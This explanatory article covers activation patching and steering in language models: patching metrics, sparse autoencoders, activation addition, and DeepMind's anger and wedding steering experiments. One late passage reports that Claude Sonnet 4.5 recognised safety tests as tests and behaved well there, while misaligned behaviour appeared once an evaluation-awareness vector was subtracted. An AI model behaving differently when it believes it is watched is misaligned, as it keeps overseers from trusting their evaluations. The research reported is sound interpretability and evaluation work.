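# Concept Steering by Activation Patching in Language Models

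## What activation patching is and how it becomes steering

Concept steering is a way of controlling what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes between input and output. A researcher chooses a concept, such as anger or the Golden Gate Bridge, finds a vector that seems to represent it inside the model, and shifts the activations along that vector as the model generates text. When the edit works, the text turns towards the concept. The prompt and the weights, which are the parameters learned in training, stay the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which modifies the weights, and prompting, which modifies the input.

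Concept steering by activation patching comes from interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A standard experiment in that field is activation patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures what changes. Steering uses a similar intervention for a different purpose, and some authors call it activation patching too.

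### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Running the model once, from tokens to a prediction, is called a forward pass. GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears in many interpretability papers, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

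In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has two working parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector of each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Apart from a normalisation step, the equations for one layer in Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, come down to two additions:

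x → x + Attention(x and the vectors of the earlier tokens)

x → x + MLP(x)

The running vector x is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for studying the residual stream: if a model spreads its representation of a concept over several layers, the pieces still add up there.

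After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then draws a token, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass.

An edit to an activation at one layer reaches every later layer at the same token and, through attention, the tokens that follow. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds there enters the computation in the same way.

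### Copying an activation from one run to another

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the technique as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a previous run on a different input. The usual demonstration uses prompts about landmarks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", completed by "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", completed by "Rome". *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of interpretability tools for non-experts, uses the same pair.

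1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activation at one layer and one token, say the residual stream at layer 20 at the last token of the landmark's name.
2. Run the model on the receiving prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the receiving prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 20 at the matching token, overwrite the activation with the stored one and let the remaining layers continue from it.
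4. Compare the logits of the third run with those of the second.

If the third run leans towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the later layers used it.

To put a number on "leans towards", Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, LD, which in this case is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They normalise the change by the gap between the two unedited runs:

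effect = (LD in the patched run − LD in the receiving run) / (LD in the source run − LD in the receiving run)

For example, if the source run gives a difference of 4, the receiving run gives −2, and the patched run gives 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap. An effect of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean it fully restored the source behaviour.

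The choice of measure affects how large a patch's effect appears. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the same three logit differences would give "Paris" a probability of 98% in the source run, 12% in the receiving run and 73% in the patched run, and the patch would seem to close 71% of the gap instead of half. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but with one reservation that also applies to steering. A patch that simply damages the model makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and can be mistaken for a gain by the right answer.

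Researchers learn little from a single patch, so they normally sweep over layers, tokens and components and plot the effects. They can patch the whole residual stream at one point, the output of one MLP or attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention), or something smaller.

How to interpret a patching result also depends on the direction of copying. Copying an activation from a run with the wanted behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Copying in the opposite direction, or noising, tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They illustrate the difference with a component C that fires only if A and B both fire. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still in the wrong state, even though A is necessary. The guidance in *PatchLens*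 that an unchanged output means the relevant information is elsewhere is therefore too strong, since the patched activation may contain that information but affect the output only in combination with another component.

What a patch can reveal depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a model given "The Colosseum is in" represents at once that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. A source prompt about the Louvre isolates the landmark, while an Italian sentence about the Colosseum isolates the language. Whatever the prompts share cancels out, and this control is the method's main strength.

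### Where the method came from

Three papers serve as the usual references, and each arrived at the operation from a different side.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin, to study gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2. In their example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of this change runs through one neuron, they patched that neuron by keeping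 "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man", then computed the ratio again. They found that much of the effect ran through relatively few components.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that it first adds the first two and stores the sum at some location. To test this, they take the activation at that location when the network runs on (4, 5, 6) and insert it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. They call this an interchange intervention, a term from their 2020 work. They applied it to two models trained on logical inference between sentences. They found that a model based on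 BERT, which scored 88% on the hardest test, partly realised the logical structure of the task, while a weaker model, which scored 46%, did not.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the method widely known in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a variant called causal tracing. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) summarises it as three runs. The first uses the intact prompt, the second adds noise to the subject tokens so that the model no longer produces the fact, and the third keeps the noise but restores one activation from the first run. The traces pointed to middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues then rewrote weights at various layers and tokens, and the rewrites worked best at that same location. Their edit was permanent because it changed the weights, but steering also involves finding a location and then intervening there to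 change the model's behaviour.

Noise is a doubtful substitute for a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with ordinary replacement subjects, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, and the clear peak around layer 16 was no longer salient. On this factual task, noise gave peaks two to five times as high for every number of neighbouring layers they tried restoring together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens gave the more concentrated effects instead. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that no normal text produces, where its mechanisms partly break, but they do not call the earlier results illusory. The same concern applies at least as strongly to steering, which also puts a model into states that its own computation did not reach.

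### From a copied activation to a steering vector

Patching changes what a model outputs, so it is steering in a weak sense. It is poorly suited to making a model write about a chosen concept, though, because the copied activation contains whatever the model had computed about the source prompt at that point, including its grammar, language and other topics. Matched prompts cancel most of this in a localisation experiment, but not every sentence a model might go on to write has a matched source prompt.

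Two methods from 2023 stand halfway between patching and steering. Both compress a few worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector, so that a model can do the task on a prompt without examples. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read the examples, and the researcher writes it over the activation in the new run. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the researcher adds it. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, cover both with one formula:

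x → α·x + λ·v

Setting α = 0 and λ = 1 replaces the activation with the vector v, while setting α = 1 adds v to the existing activation. Da Silva and colleagues tested such methods on up to 36 models and found that the results varied widely. Several model families showed no improvement or even a decline, so neither replacement nor addition can be assumed to work on a given model.

Concept steering departs further from the original experiment because its vector no longer comes from a single run and is meant to represent only one concept. Researchers justify using such a vector with the linear representation hypothesis, according to which models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues note that steering can work without the hypothesis holding everywhere, as long as approximate linear structure is common and stable. Researchers obtain the direction in several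 ways, for example by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. Sometimes a single neuron is enough. Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea in language models back to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a unit whose value researchers fixed to give generated text a desired sentiment.

A patch usually acts at one token or a few, and the researcher compares the logits of two possible answers. A steering edit typically acts at every token while the model writes a whole passage, which someone must then judge. That judgment is a much less precise measurement than a logit difference.

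Interpretability researchers can steer a model to test whether a direction affects its behavior. A direction may be active whenever a text mentions bridges and still have no influence on what the model does. Geiger and colleagues point out that a probe, a small classifier that detects information in activations, can succeed on information that plays no causal role. Templeton and colleagues make the same point about the example texts they use to label directions. If pushing the model along the supposed bridge direction makes it write about bridges, that is causal evidence for the label.

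### Sparse autoencoders

Much recent steering takes its directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with the number that gives its activity on a token, is a feature. The version in Templeton and colleagues has two layers. The encoder computes the activity of feature i:

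fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

In this equation eᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned number, and ReLU a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder adds up the directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, and a constant vector b₀:

SAE(x) = b₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Training minimises the average of the following quantity over many activations, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and λ a constant:

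‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ·(f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)·‖d₂‖ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The λ term grows with the total activity, so training leaves most features at zero on any given token. It includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the network could lower the term by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts an SAE should learn. After training, they inspect a feature, mostly by collecting the texts on which it is most active, and name it. The decomposition is incomplete. In the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 of as many as 34 million features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The remainder, error(x) = x − SAE(x), may contain information that the model's output depends on.

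### Four edits in one notation

Let x be the activation that the model has computed, d a concept direction of length 1, and f(x) the number that says how strongly the concept is present in x. Four edits cover nearly all of the cases:

- Replacement puts a vector s from another run in the place of x.
- Addition gives x + a·d, with the same a on every token.
- Clamping gives x + (c − f(x))·d, so that the activity becomes c whatever it was before.
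- Ablation is clamping with c = 0, which gives x − f(x)·d.

Ablation can also mean a cruder edit, setting an entire activation to zero, which removes the concept along with everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda use the word this way. Stoehr and colleagues study multiplying the whole activation by a number, which strengthens or weakens what it already contains without adding a new direction.

The clamping formula may look unlike what people do with an SAE in practice. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into reconstruction and error, set one feature in the reconstruction to the value they want, leave the error unchanged, and pass the sum to the next layers. The result is the same. Write x = SAE(x) + error(x) and change the activity of feature j from fⱼ(x) to c. The decoder is a plain sum, so the reconstruction changes by (c − fⱼ(x))·dⱼ and by nothing else. Adding the error back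 gives

SAE(x) + (c − fⱼ(x))·dⱼ + error(x) = x + (c − fⱼ(x))·dⱼ

All the other features cancel out of the calculation, and so do the constant b₀ and the error.

In a small example comparing addition, clamping and replacement, activations have three numbers, the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and, for simplicity, f(x) = d · x. The first token has x = (2, 1, 0), so f(x) = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding 4d gives (2 + 2.4, 1 + 3.2, 0) = (4.4, 4.2, 0). Clamping to 6 gives the same vector, because it also adds (6 − 2)·d = 4d. The second token has x = (0, 5, 1) and a higher activity of 4. Adding 4d raises the activity to 8, while clamping adds only 2d and raises it to 6. For replacement, the source vector is s = (2, 6, 3), which also has an activity of 6.

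| Edit | Result for (2, 1, 0) | Activity | Result for (0, 5, 1) | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 5, 1) | 4 |
| Replacement by (2, 6, 3) | (2, 6, 3) | 6 | (2, 6, 3) | 6 |
| Addition of 4d | (4.4, 4.2, 0) | 6 | (2.4, 8.2, 1) | 8 |
| Clamping to 6 | (4.4, 4.2, 0) | 6 | (1.2, 6.6, 1) | 6 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | (−2.4, 1.8, 1) | 0 |

Replacement brings the concept to the same level as clamping does, but it also changes the third coordinate, which is unrelated to d, to 3 from its original value of 0 or 1. The later layers therefore receive the source run's value for whatever that coordinate represents. The other edits don't change it.

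To follow the error term through the same numbers, suppose that an SAE has only this one feature active on the first token and no constant. Its reconstruction is 2d = (1.2, 1.6, 0), and the error is (0.8, −0.6, 0). Clamping the feature to 6 changes the reconstruction to (3.6, 4.8, 0), and adding the error gives (4.4, 4.2, 0), as the formula requires. Without the error term, the model would instead receive (3.6, 4.8, 0). Even clamping the feature to its existing value of 2 would then change the activation from (2, 1, 0) to (1.2, 1.6, 0), and any effect on the text would come from the SAE's flaws rather than the concept.

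The formula also shows how close clamping is to patching in the strict sense. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that one can patch individual SAE features. The researcher runs the source prompt, reads off the feature's activity f(s), and gives the feature this value in the receiving run. The result is x + (f(s) − f(x))·d, which is clamping with c = f(s). In a patch, c is a value the model produced on an actual text, whereas in steering the researcher picks c, and it may lie far outside anything the model produces on its own. The algebra doesn't show whether the model responds to such a value as it would to a copied one, so this has to be tested by experiment.

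In practice, addition and clamping coincide more often than the table suggests. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, and where f(x) = 0, clamping to c and adding c·d are the same edit. They differ on tokens where the feature is already active, which become more common as steering succeeds. Once the model is writing about bridges, the new tokens activate the bridge feature on their own. Addition then adds c to that activity, while clamping holds it at c.

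Unlike in the simplified example, the encoder vector eⱼ and the direction dⱼ differ in a real SAE, so running the edited activation through the encoder again may not give the feature a value of exactly c.

### What a full description of an intervention states

Papers often report a steering experiment as "we amplified the feature for X", which is not enough detail for another group to repeat it. A full description states seven things.

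- The site, meaning which vector inside the layer receives the edit. It may be the output of attention, the output of the MLP, or the residual stream after both. For a single neuron it also matters whether the edit comes before or after the neuron's activation function.
- The layer or layers.
- The token positions: one token of the prompt, all of the prompt, only the newly written tokens, or everything. Stoehr and colleagues treat each combination of layer, position and site as a separate intervention point. For a prompt of 19 tokens in GPT2-XL, a single site per layer already gives 19 × 48 = 912 of them.
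- The direction and its origin. For an SAE feature this means the particular SAE and the index of the feature, and in every case the length of the vector, since doubling the length doubles an additive edit.
- The operation: replacement, addition, clamping, ablation or scaling. With an SAE, the description should add what happens to the error term.
- The strength, with its unit. Templeton and colleagues count in multiples of the highest activity that a feature reached on the SAE's training data, so a strength of 10 is ten times that maximum. Elsewhere a strength of 10 may be a plain number added to one neuron. The two figures are not comparable.
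- The sampling settings, along with the prompt. These include the temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable token, any cut-off for improbable tokens, and the length of the text.

Patching experiments seldom need sampling settings, because they use logits directly from the forward pass. In steering, these settings can decide the outcome, since a single sample at a high temperature may mention a bridge by chance or become incoherent for reasons unrelated to the edit.

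### Two meanings of "activation patching"

Papers disagree about which of these edits count as activation patching. In the strict sense, used by Heimersheim and Nanda and by *PatchLens*, patching means copying an activation from another run. That run can use a different model instead of a different prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026), for example, keeps the input fixed and copies activations from a specialised model into the base model.

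Da Silva and colleagues define the term more broadly, as "replacing or updating" internal activations with another vector, which makes additive steering a kind of patching. The survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, is consistent with the strict usage. It covers methods that act on a model's representations without fully replacing them, so it excludes activation patching.

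*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the broad sense. Takahashi and colleagues raise a single neuron in a language model they designed and call this "activation patching with the goal of concept steering". They add a constant δ to that neuron at every position. In the notation above, d is the vector with a 1 at that neuron and zeros elsewhere, and a is δ. They have grounds for the term, since they want to establish a causal link between a neuron and the output, and they cite Geiger and colleagues for that kind of experiment. But "additive steering" describes the edit better, because a reader who takes "activation patching" strictly will expect a source prompt and a second run to copy from, and there is neither.

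Takahashi and colleagues cite three precedents for concept steering. One is *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The other two are easy to misidentify by author name. "Conmy" refers to *Activation steering with SAEs* (2024), by Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, which is part of a progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Conmy is also the first author of *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a different paper about finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, which the patching literature cites far more often. "Kim" refers to Dahye Kim, who wrote *Concept Steerers* (2025) with Ghadiyaram, not to Been Kim, whose 2018 work on concept activation vectors also represents human concepts as directions in a network.

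The three works are cited for steering methods other than strict patching. Templeton and colleagues clamp features. Kim and Ghadiyaram take the SAE's reconstruction of a whole phrase that names the concept, multiply it by a strength λ, and add it to the text embedding that guides an image generator. Because they reconstruct a whole phrase, their direction is usually a blend of several features. Conmy and Nanda steer a language model, GPT-2 XL, with features for anger and weddings.

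## Conmy and Nanda: anger and wedding features in GPT-2 XL

Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tested whether SAE features could improve activation addition, a steering method that another group had demonstrated on GPT-2 XL in 2023. Their experiments appeared in April 2024 in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of short research notes. In an accompanying summary, Google DeepMind described the notes as preliminary work that fell short of the team's bar for a paper and was probably wrong in places.

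### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, build a steering vector from just two prompts. One shows the desired property and the other shows its opposite or absence, for example "Anger" and "Calm".

1. Pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and store the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
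3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient c, add it to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue.

With p and n for the activations of the two prompts at a given position, the edit at that position is

x → x + c·(p − n)

The steering vector is therefore a short list of vectors, one for each token position in the prompt pair, and it changes activations only at the first few tokens of the user's prompt.

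GPT-2 XL splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger" and "Calm" into "Ca" and "lm". Each word follows a marker that opens every text. The model reads from left to right, so the marker has the same activation in both runs and the difference there is zero. If the user's prompt is "I think you're", the difference between "An" and "Ca" is added at "I", and the difference between "ger" and "lm" is added at "think". The remaining tokens get no edit.

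The method needs no training and can be very effective. When Turner and colleagues tested a wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of continuations contained a wedding word at the best layer, against about 2% without steering. Their published demonstrations are less representative, because they tried prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, generated three continuations for each, and showed the most compelling one. Conmy and Nanda took both their anger and wedding vectors from these demonstrations.

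The difference between two prompts' activations also includes anything besides the intended concept that distinguishes "ger" from "lm" at layer 20, such as the spelling of the two fragments. Researchers can use an SAE to list these contents and discard the unwanted ones.

### The SAEs and the two measures

Conmy and Nanda trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL. Each SAE had 131,072 features, about 82 per residual stream dimension, with around 60 active on an average token. To check how much information an SAE loses, they replaced the residual stream with its reconstruction and measured the model's cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from 5.6% to 4.7%. Setting the residual stream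 to zero instead raised the loss above 10.

Conmy and Nanda did not consider this a particularly good SAE, because most of its features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. Steering with a single feature doesn't introduce the SAE's reconstruction error, though, because it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

To compare steering vectors, Conmy and Nanda needed to know whether each vector brought out the concept and whether it impaired the model. They tested for the concept by generating continuations and calculating the share that contained at least one word from a target list. The wedding list came from Turner and colleagues, whose paper gives nine words, including "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon". Conmy and Nanda compiled the anger list with two text-processing libraries and then filtered it by hand.

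Conmy and Nanda measured damage to the model with what they call the spliced loss. They added the steering vector while the model processed 1,024-token passages of pretraining text, then averaged the cross-entropy loss over the tokens after the edited positions. The model generated no text in this test. Scoring it on its own output could have given a badly damaged model a very low loss. Suppose steering makes a model give 99% probability to "the" at every step. It would generate "the the the", with a loss of −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, per token. On real text, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over 50,000 other tokens, the loss would be about 15 at every token other than "the".

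The spliced loss measures how well the steered model predicts existing text, which is only an indirect measure of how coherent the model's own writing is. A vector that steers the model towards weddings should also make it somewhat worse at predicting text about football, so part of the rise in loss may be the intended effect.

A larger coefficient usually raises both the success rate and the loss. Comparing two vectors at one coefficient would also be misleading because an SAE direction has length 1, whereas the original steering vector is about as long as the residual stream itself. Conmy and Nanda therefore varied the coefficient and plotted a curve for each vector. One vector is a Pareto improvement over another if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. For a whole curve, this means a higher success rate at the same loss, or a lower loss at the same success rate.

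### One feature for anger

For anger, Conmy and Nanda ran "Anger" through the model and checked which SAE features were active on "ger" at layer 20. The strongest feature accounted for 16% of the summed activity. They identified it as an anger feature from the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose logits its direction raises. They then added this direction alone at "think" in "I think you're" and compared it with the full "Anger" minus "Calm" vector.

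The single feature was a Pareto improvement over the original vector, even though it was only one component of the activation on "ger", acted at one token instead of two, and included nothing from "Calm". Most of the original vector was apparently unnecessary for making the model's output angry, and some of it was harmful.

In the sample continuations, the researchers added the direction multiplied by 820, just over 30 times the feature's activation on "ger" itself. The model would be unlikely to produce such a large value on its own, yet the four published continuations are in fluent, if aimless, English.

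Those four samples also show how rough the word list is. Three count as successes because of an insult in the first sentence. The other begins "I think you're a fool" and goes on to scold the reader, but it contains no word from the list, and Conmy and Nanda call it a likely false negative. The list can also overcount, as with one success that calls the reader an idiot and then turns into a story about a package with a letter inside. Both vectors were scored with the same list, so these errors need not favour either, but they could if steering with the feature produced more listed insults and steering with the full vector produced more unlisted ones. The prompt also makes the task easy, since "I think you're" is one or two words away from an insult.

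### Several failures and one success with weddings

The original wedding vector is the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The second sentence is two tokens longer, so the first needs two padding spaces, and from the third token on the sentences are out of step:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
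| Added | opening marker | I | talk | about | weddings | constantly | space | space |
| Subtracted | opening marker | I | do | not | talk | about | weddings | constantly |

At "weddings", the subtraction removes "talk". The "weddings" of the negative sentence is subtracted two positions later, from a space.

Conmy and Nanda could interpret almost all of the strong features in this vector. At "weddings", they found two wedding features, with activations of 63 and 37, as well as one for plurals and one for the second half of the word "Weddings". At "constantly", they found features for that word, for similar words such as "routinely", and for the ending "-ly". Many of these features relate more to spelling and grammar than to weddings. The strongest feature, at 64, responded to spaces.

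Their first attempt followed the method they had used for anger. They decomposed the activations of the positive sentence and kept only seven features that looked relevant, such as those for weddings and "talking about". The result was worse than the original vector on both measures. Evidently, either a feature with a sensible label can steer the model poorly, or some of the discarded features contributed to the effect.

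To test whether the SAE had lost something essential, Conmy and Nanda passed both sentences through it and subtracted one full reconstruction from the other, leaving out only the error term. The resulting vector did notably worse than the original at medium lengths and slightly better at small and large ones. The SAE had therefore kept most of what made the original vector work, and the main problem was the choice of features.

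They then kept only the last three positions and, at each position, the ten strongest features of each sentence. Using only the top features of the positive sentence gave a weak vector. Including the top three or five features active only in the negative sentence improved it drastically. The first three of these seemed to represent the word "constantly", which the method subtracts at the final position. Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting "constantly" would make a model talk about weddings. They suggest that the features may affect the model in an unexpected way, or that their measures are limited.

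In the last experiment, Conmy and Nanda started from the original vector rather than an SAE reconstruction and removed the directions of two features that responded to the padding spaces. This is ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activation. The cleaned vector was a Pareto improvement over the original. This use of an SAE doesn't depend on a good reconstruction, because whatever the SAE fails to capture stays in the vector. However, the flaw came from the prompt pair, and two sentences of equal length would have needed no padding. A reader of the post suggested averaging over many prompt pairs so that accidental differences cancel, and the team replied that it had not tried this yet.

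### How much two concepts can show

The anger result is good evidence that at least some SAE features have a causal role in the model. Conmy and Nanda stress this point and say they had thought it much less likely before the experiment.

Two concepts on one model are too few to show how often a feature will steer better than a contrast between prompts. Both concepts came from demonstrations that somebody had already selected because they worked. Conmy and Nanda tested each on a single opening phrase, and they compared their vectors with the original ones but not with a random direction of the same length or with a plain instruction. For the wedding vector, they also tried many subsets of features and judged them all by the same two measures, so some of the improvement may come from overfitting to those measures. Even if the results are taken at face value, picking features by their labels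 worked once and failed once.

### Choosing a vector by its measured effect

Conmy returned to the problem the same year in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024), which starts from the observation that a feature's effects can differ from what activates it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, one feature responds to the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. Another responds to the word "say" and raises a feature for "Hello".

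They measure such effects by generating text with a steering vector, feeding the text back through the model, and recording the average activity of every SAE feature. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gives the vector's effect, a list of 16,384 numbers. They repeated this for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear map that predicts the effect y of any vector x:

y ≈ xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written Mⱼ, is the direction in which a steering vector should point to raise feature j the most, according to the map. The constant b contains the changes that steering tends to cause whatever the vector, mostly in features that are active on a large share of tokens. SAE-targeted steering, or SAE-TS, uses the vector

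s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and rescales it to length 1. The formula has no explicit penalty for side effects on other features, but the training data supply one. For each of the 50,000 vectors, the researchers chose the strength that raised the model's loss by 0.5. A direction that disturbs many features reaches this limit at a low strength, so its measured effect on the target is small and the map learns to avoid it.

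They tested the method on nine topics, starting each text from "I think" and adding the vector at every token, including those in the opening. GPT-4o mini rated how well each text met the goal and how coherent it was. The final score multiplies the two ratings, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the highest score each method reached at any strength. The contrast vector averages the differences between sets of positive and negative prompts, much as the reader of the earlier post proposed.

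| Goal | Contrast vector | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.230 |
| Christian | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.345 |
| Conspiracy | 0.115 | 0.210 | 0.386 |
| French | 0.332 | 0.059 | 0.304 |
| London | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.575 |
| Love | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.443 |
| Praise | 0.129 | 0.279 | 0.275 |
| Want to die | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.199 |
| Wedding | 0.212 | 0.239 | 0.550 |

The rankings for both 2024 concepts on GPT-2 XL are reversed on Gemma, where the plain anger feature scores slightly below the contrast vector and the plain wedding feature slightly above it. This doesn't refute the earlier measurements, because the model, SAE, contrast vectors and scoring all differ between the studies, but it does mean that neither result holds for anger or weddings in general. Across all nine goals, the plain feature scores higher on five and the contrast vector on four.

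SAE-TS beats both on seven goals, often by a wide margin, and on eight of nine in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Some of the margin may come from how the judge, GPT-4o mini, scores text. Unsteered text scored 0.64 for coherence, and SAE-TS raised this to about 0.71 before it fell again at higher strengths. Chalnev and colleagues traced the rise to the subtracted term Mb, which by itself makes the model write more proper nouns, and they suspect that the judge may score text higher just for containing them. SAE-TS can target only concepts for which the SAE has a feature.

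A later paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), sorts features by whether they mainly respond to the input or mainly influence the output, and proposes an efficient way to find the useful ones. This distinction may explain why the wedding vector failed, since several of its seven features looked like detectors of particular words. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) treats SAE-TS as the prime example of an approach that learns a general map from interventions to feature effects. The other main approach uses labelled datasets to decide which features to combine for a particular task.

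### DeepMind gives SAE research lower priority

In 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy, Nanda and colleagues had looked for a practical task on which SAEs would be competitive with simple methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including intent disguised by jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected that a classifier using only a few SAE features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and would therefore work better on new datasets and jailbreaks.

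An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

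Smith and colleagues say that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cite others' negative findings on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). For instance, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. Smith's team argues that if SAEs were a real leap in interpretability, it should be easy to find tasks on which they outperform other methods, but researchers had found few. The team still valued SAEs for exploration and had used them to discover accidental formatting differences in its own training data.

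The team's main experiment concerned detection, so it bears on steering only indirectly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) discusses a direct comparison on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, like "Anger" minus "Calm", and SAEs did not improve on it. The DeepMind team notes that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal, but considers this unlikely.

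In the same post, the team concludes that SAEs are good for finding unexpected concepts, but that a researcher who already knows the concept does better to build a dataset for it. The team continued to work on SAEs, and in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, in response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models carry out complex tasks. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends particular SAEs from this collection for steering.

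Labelled data may also improve SAE steering itself. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept only the features that scored well on a test of their influence on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one separately. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, the selected features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but worse than telling the model in the prompt what to write about.

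## Templeton et al.: clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

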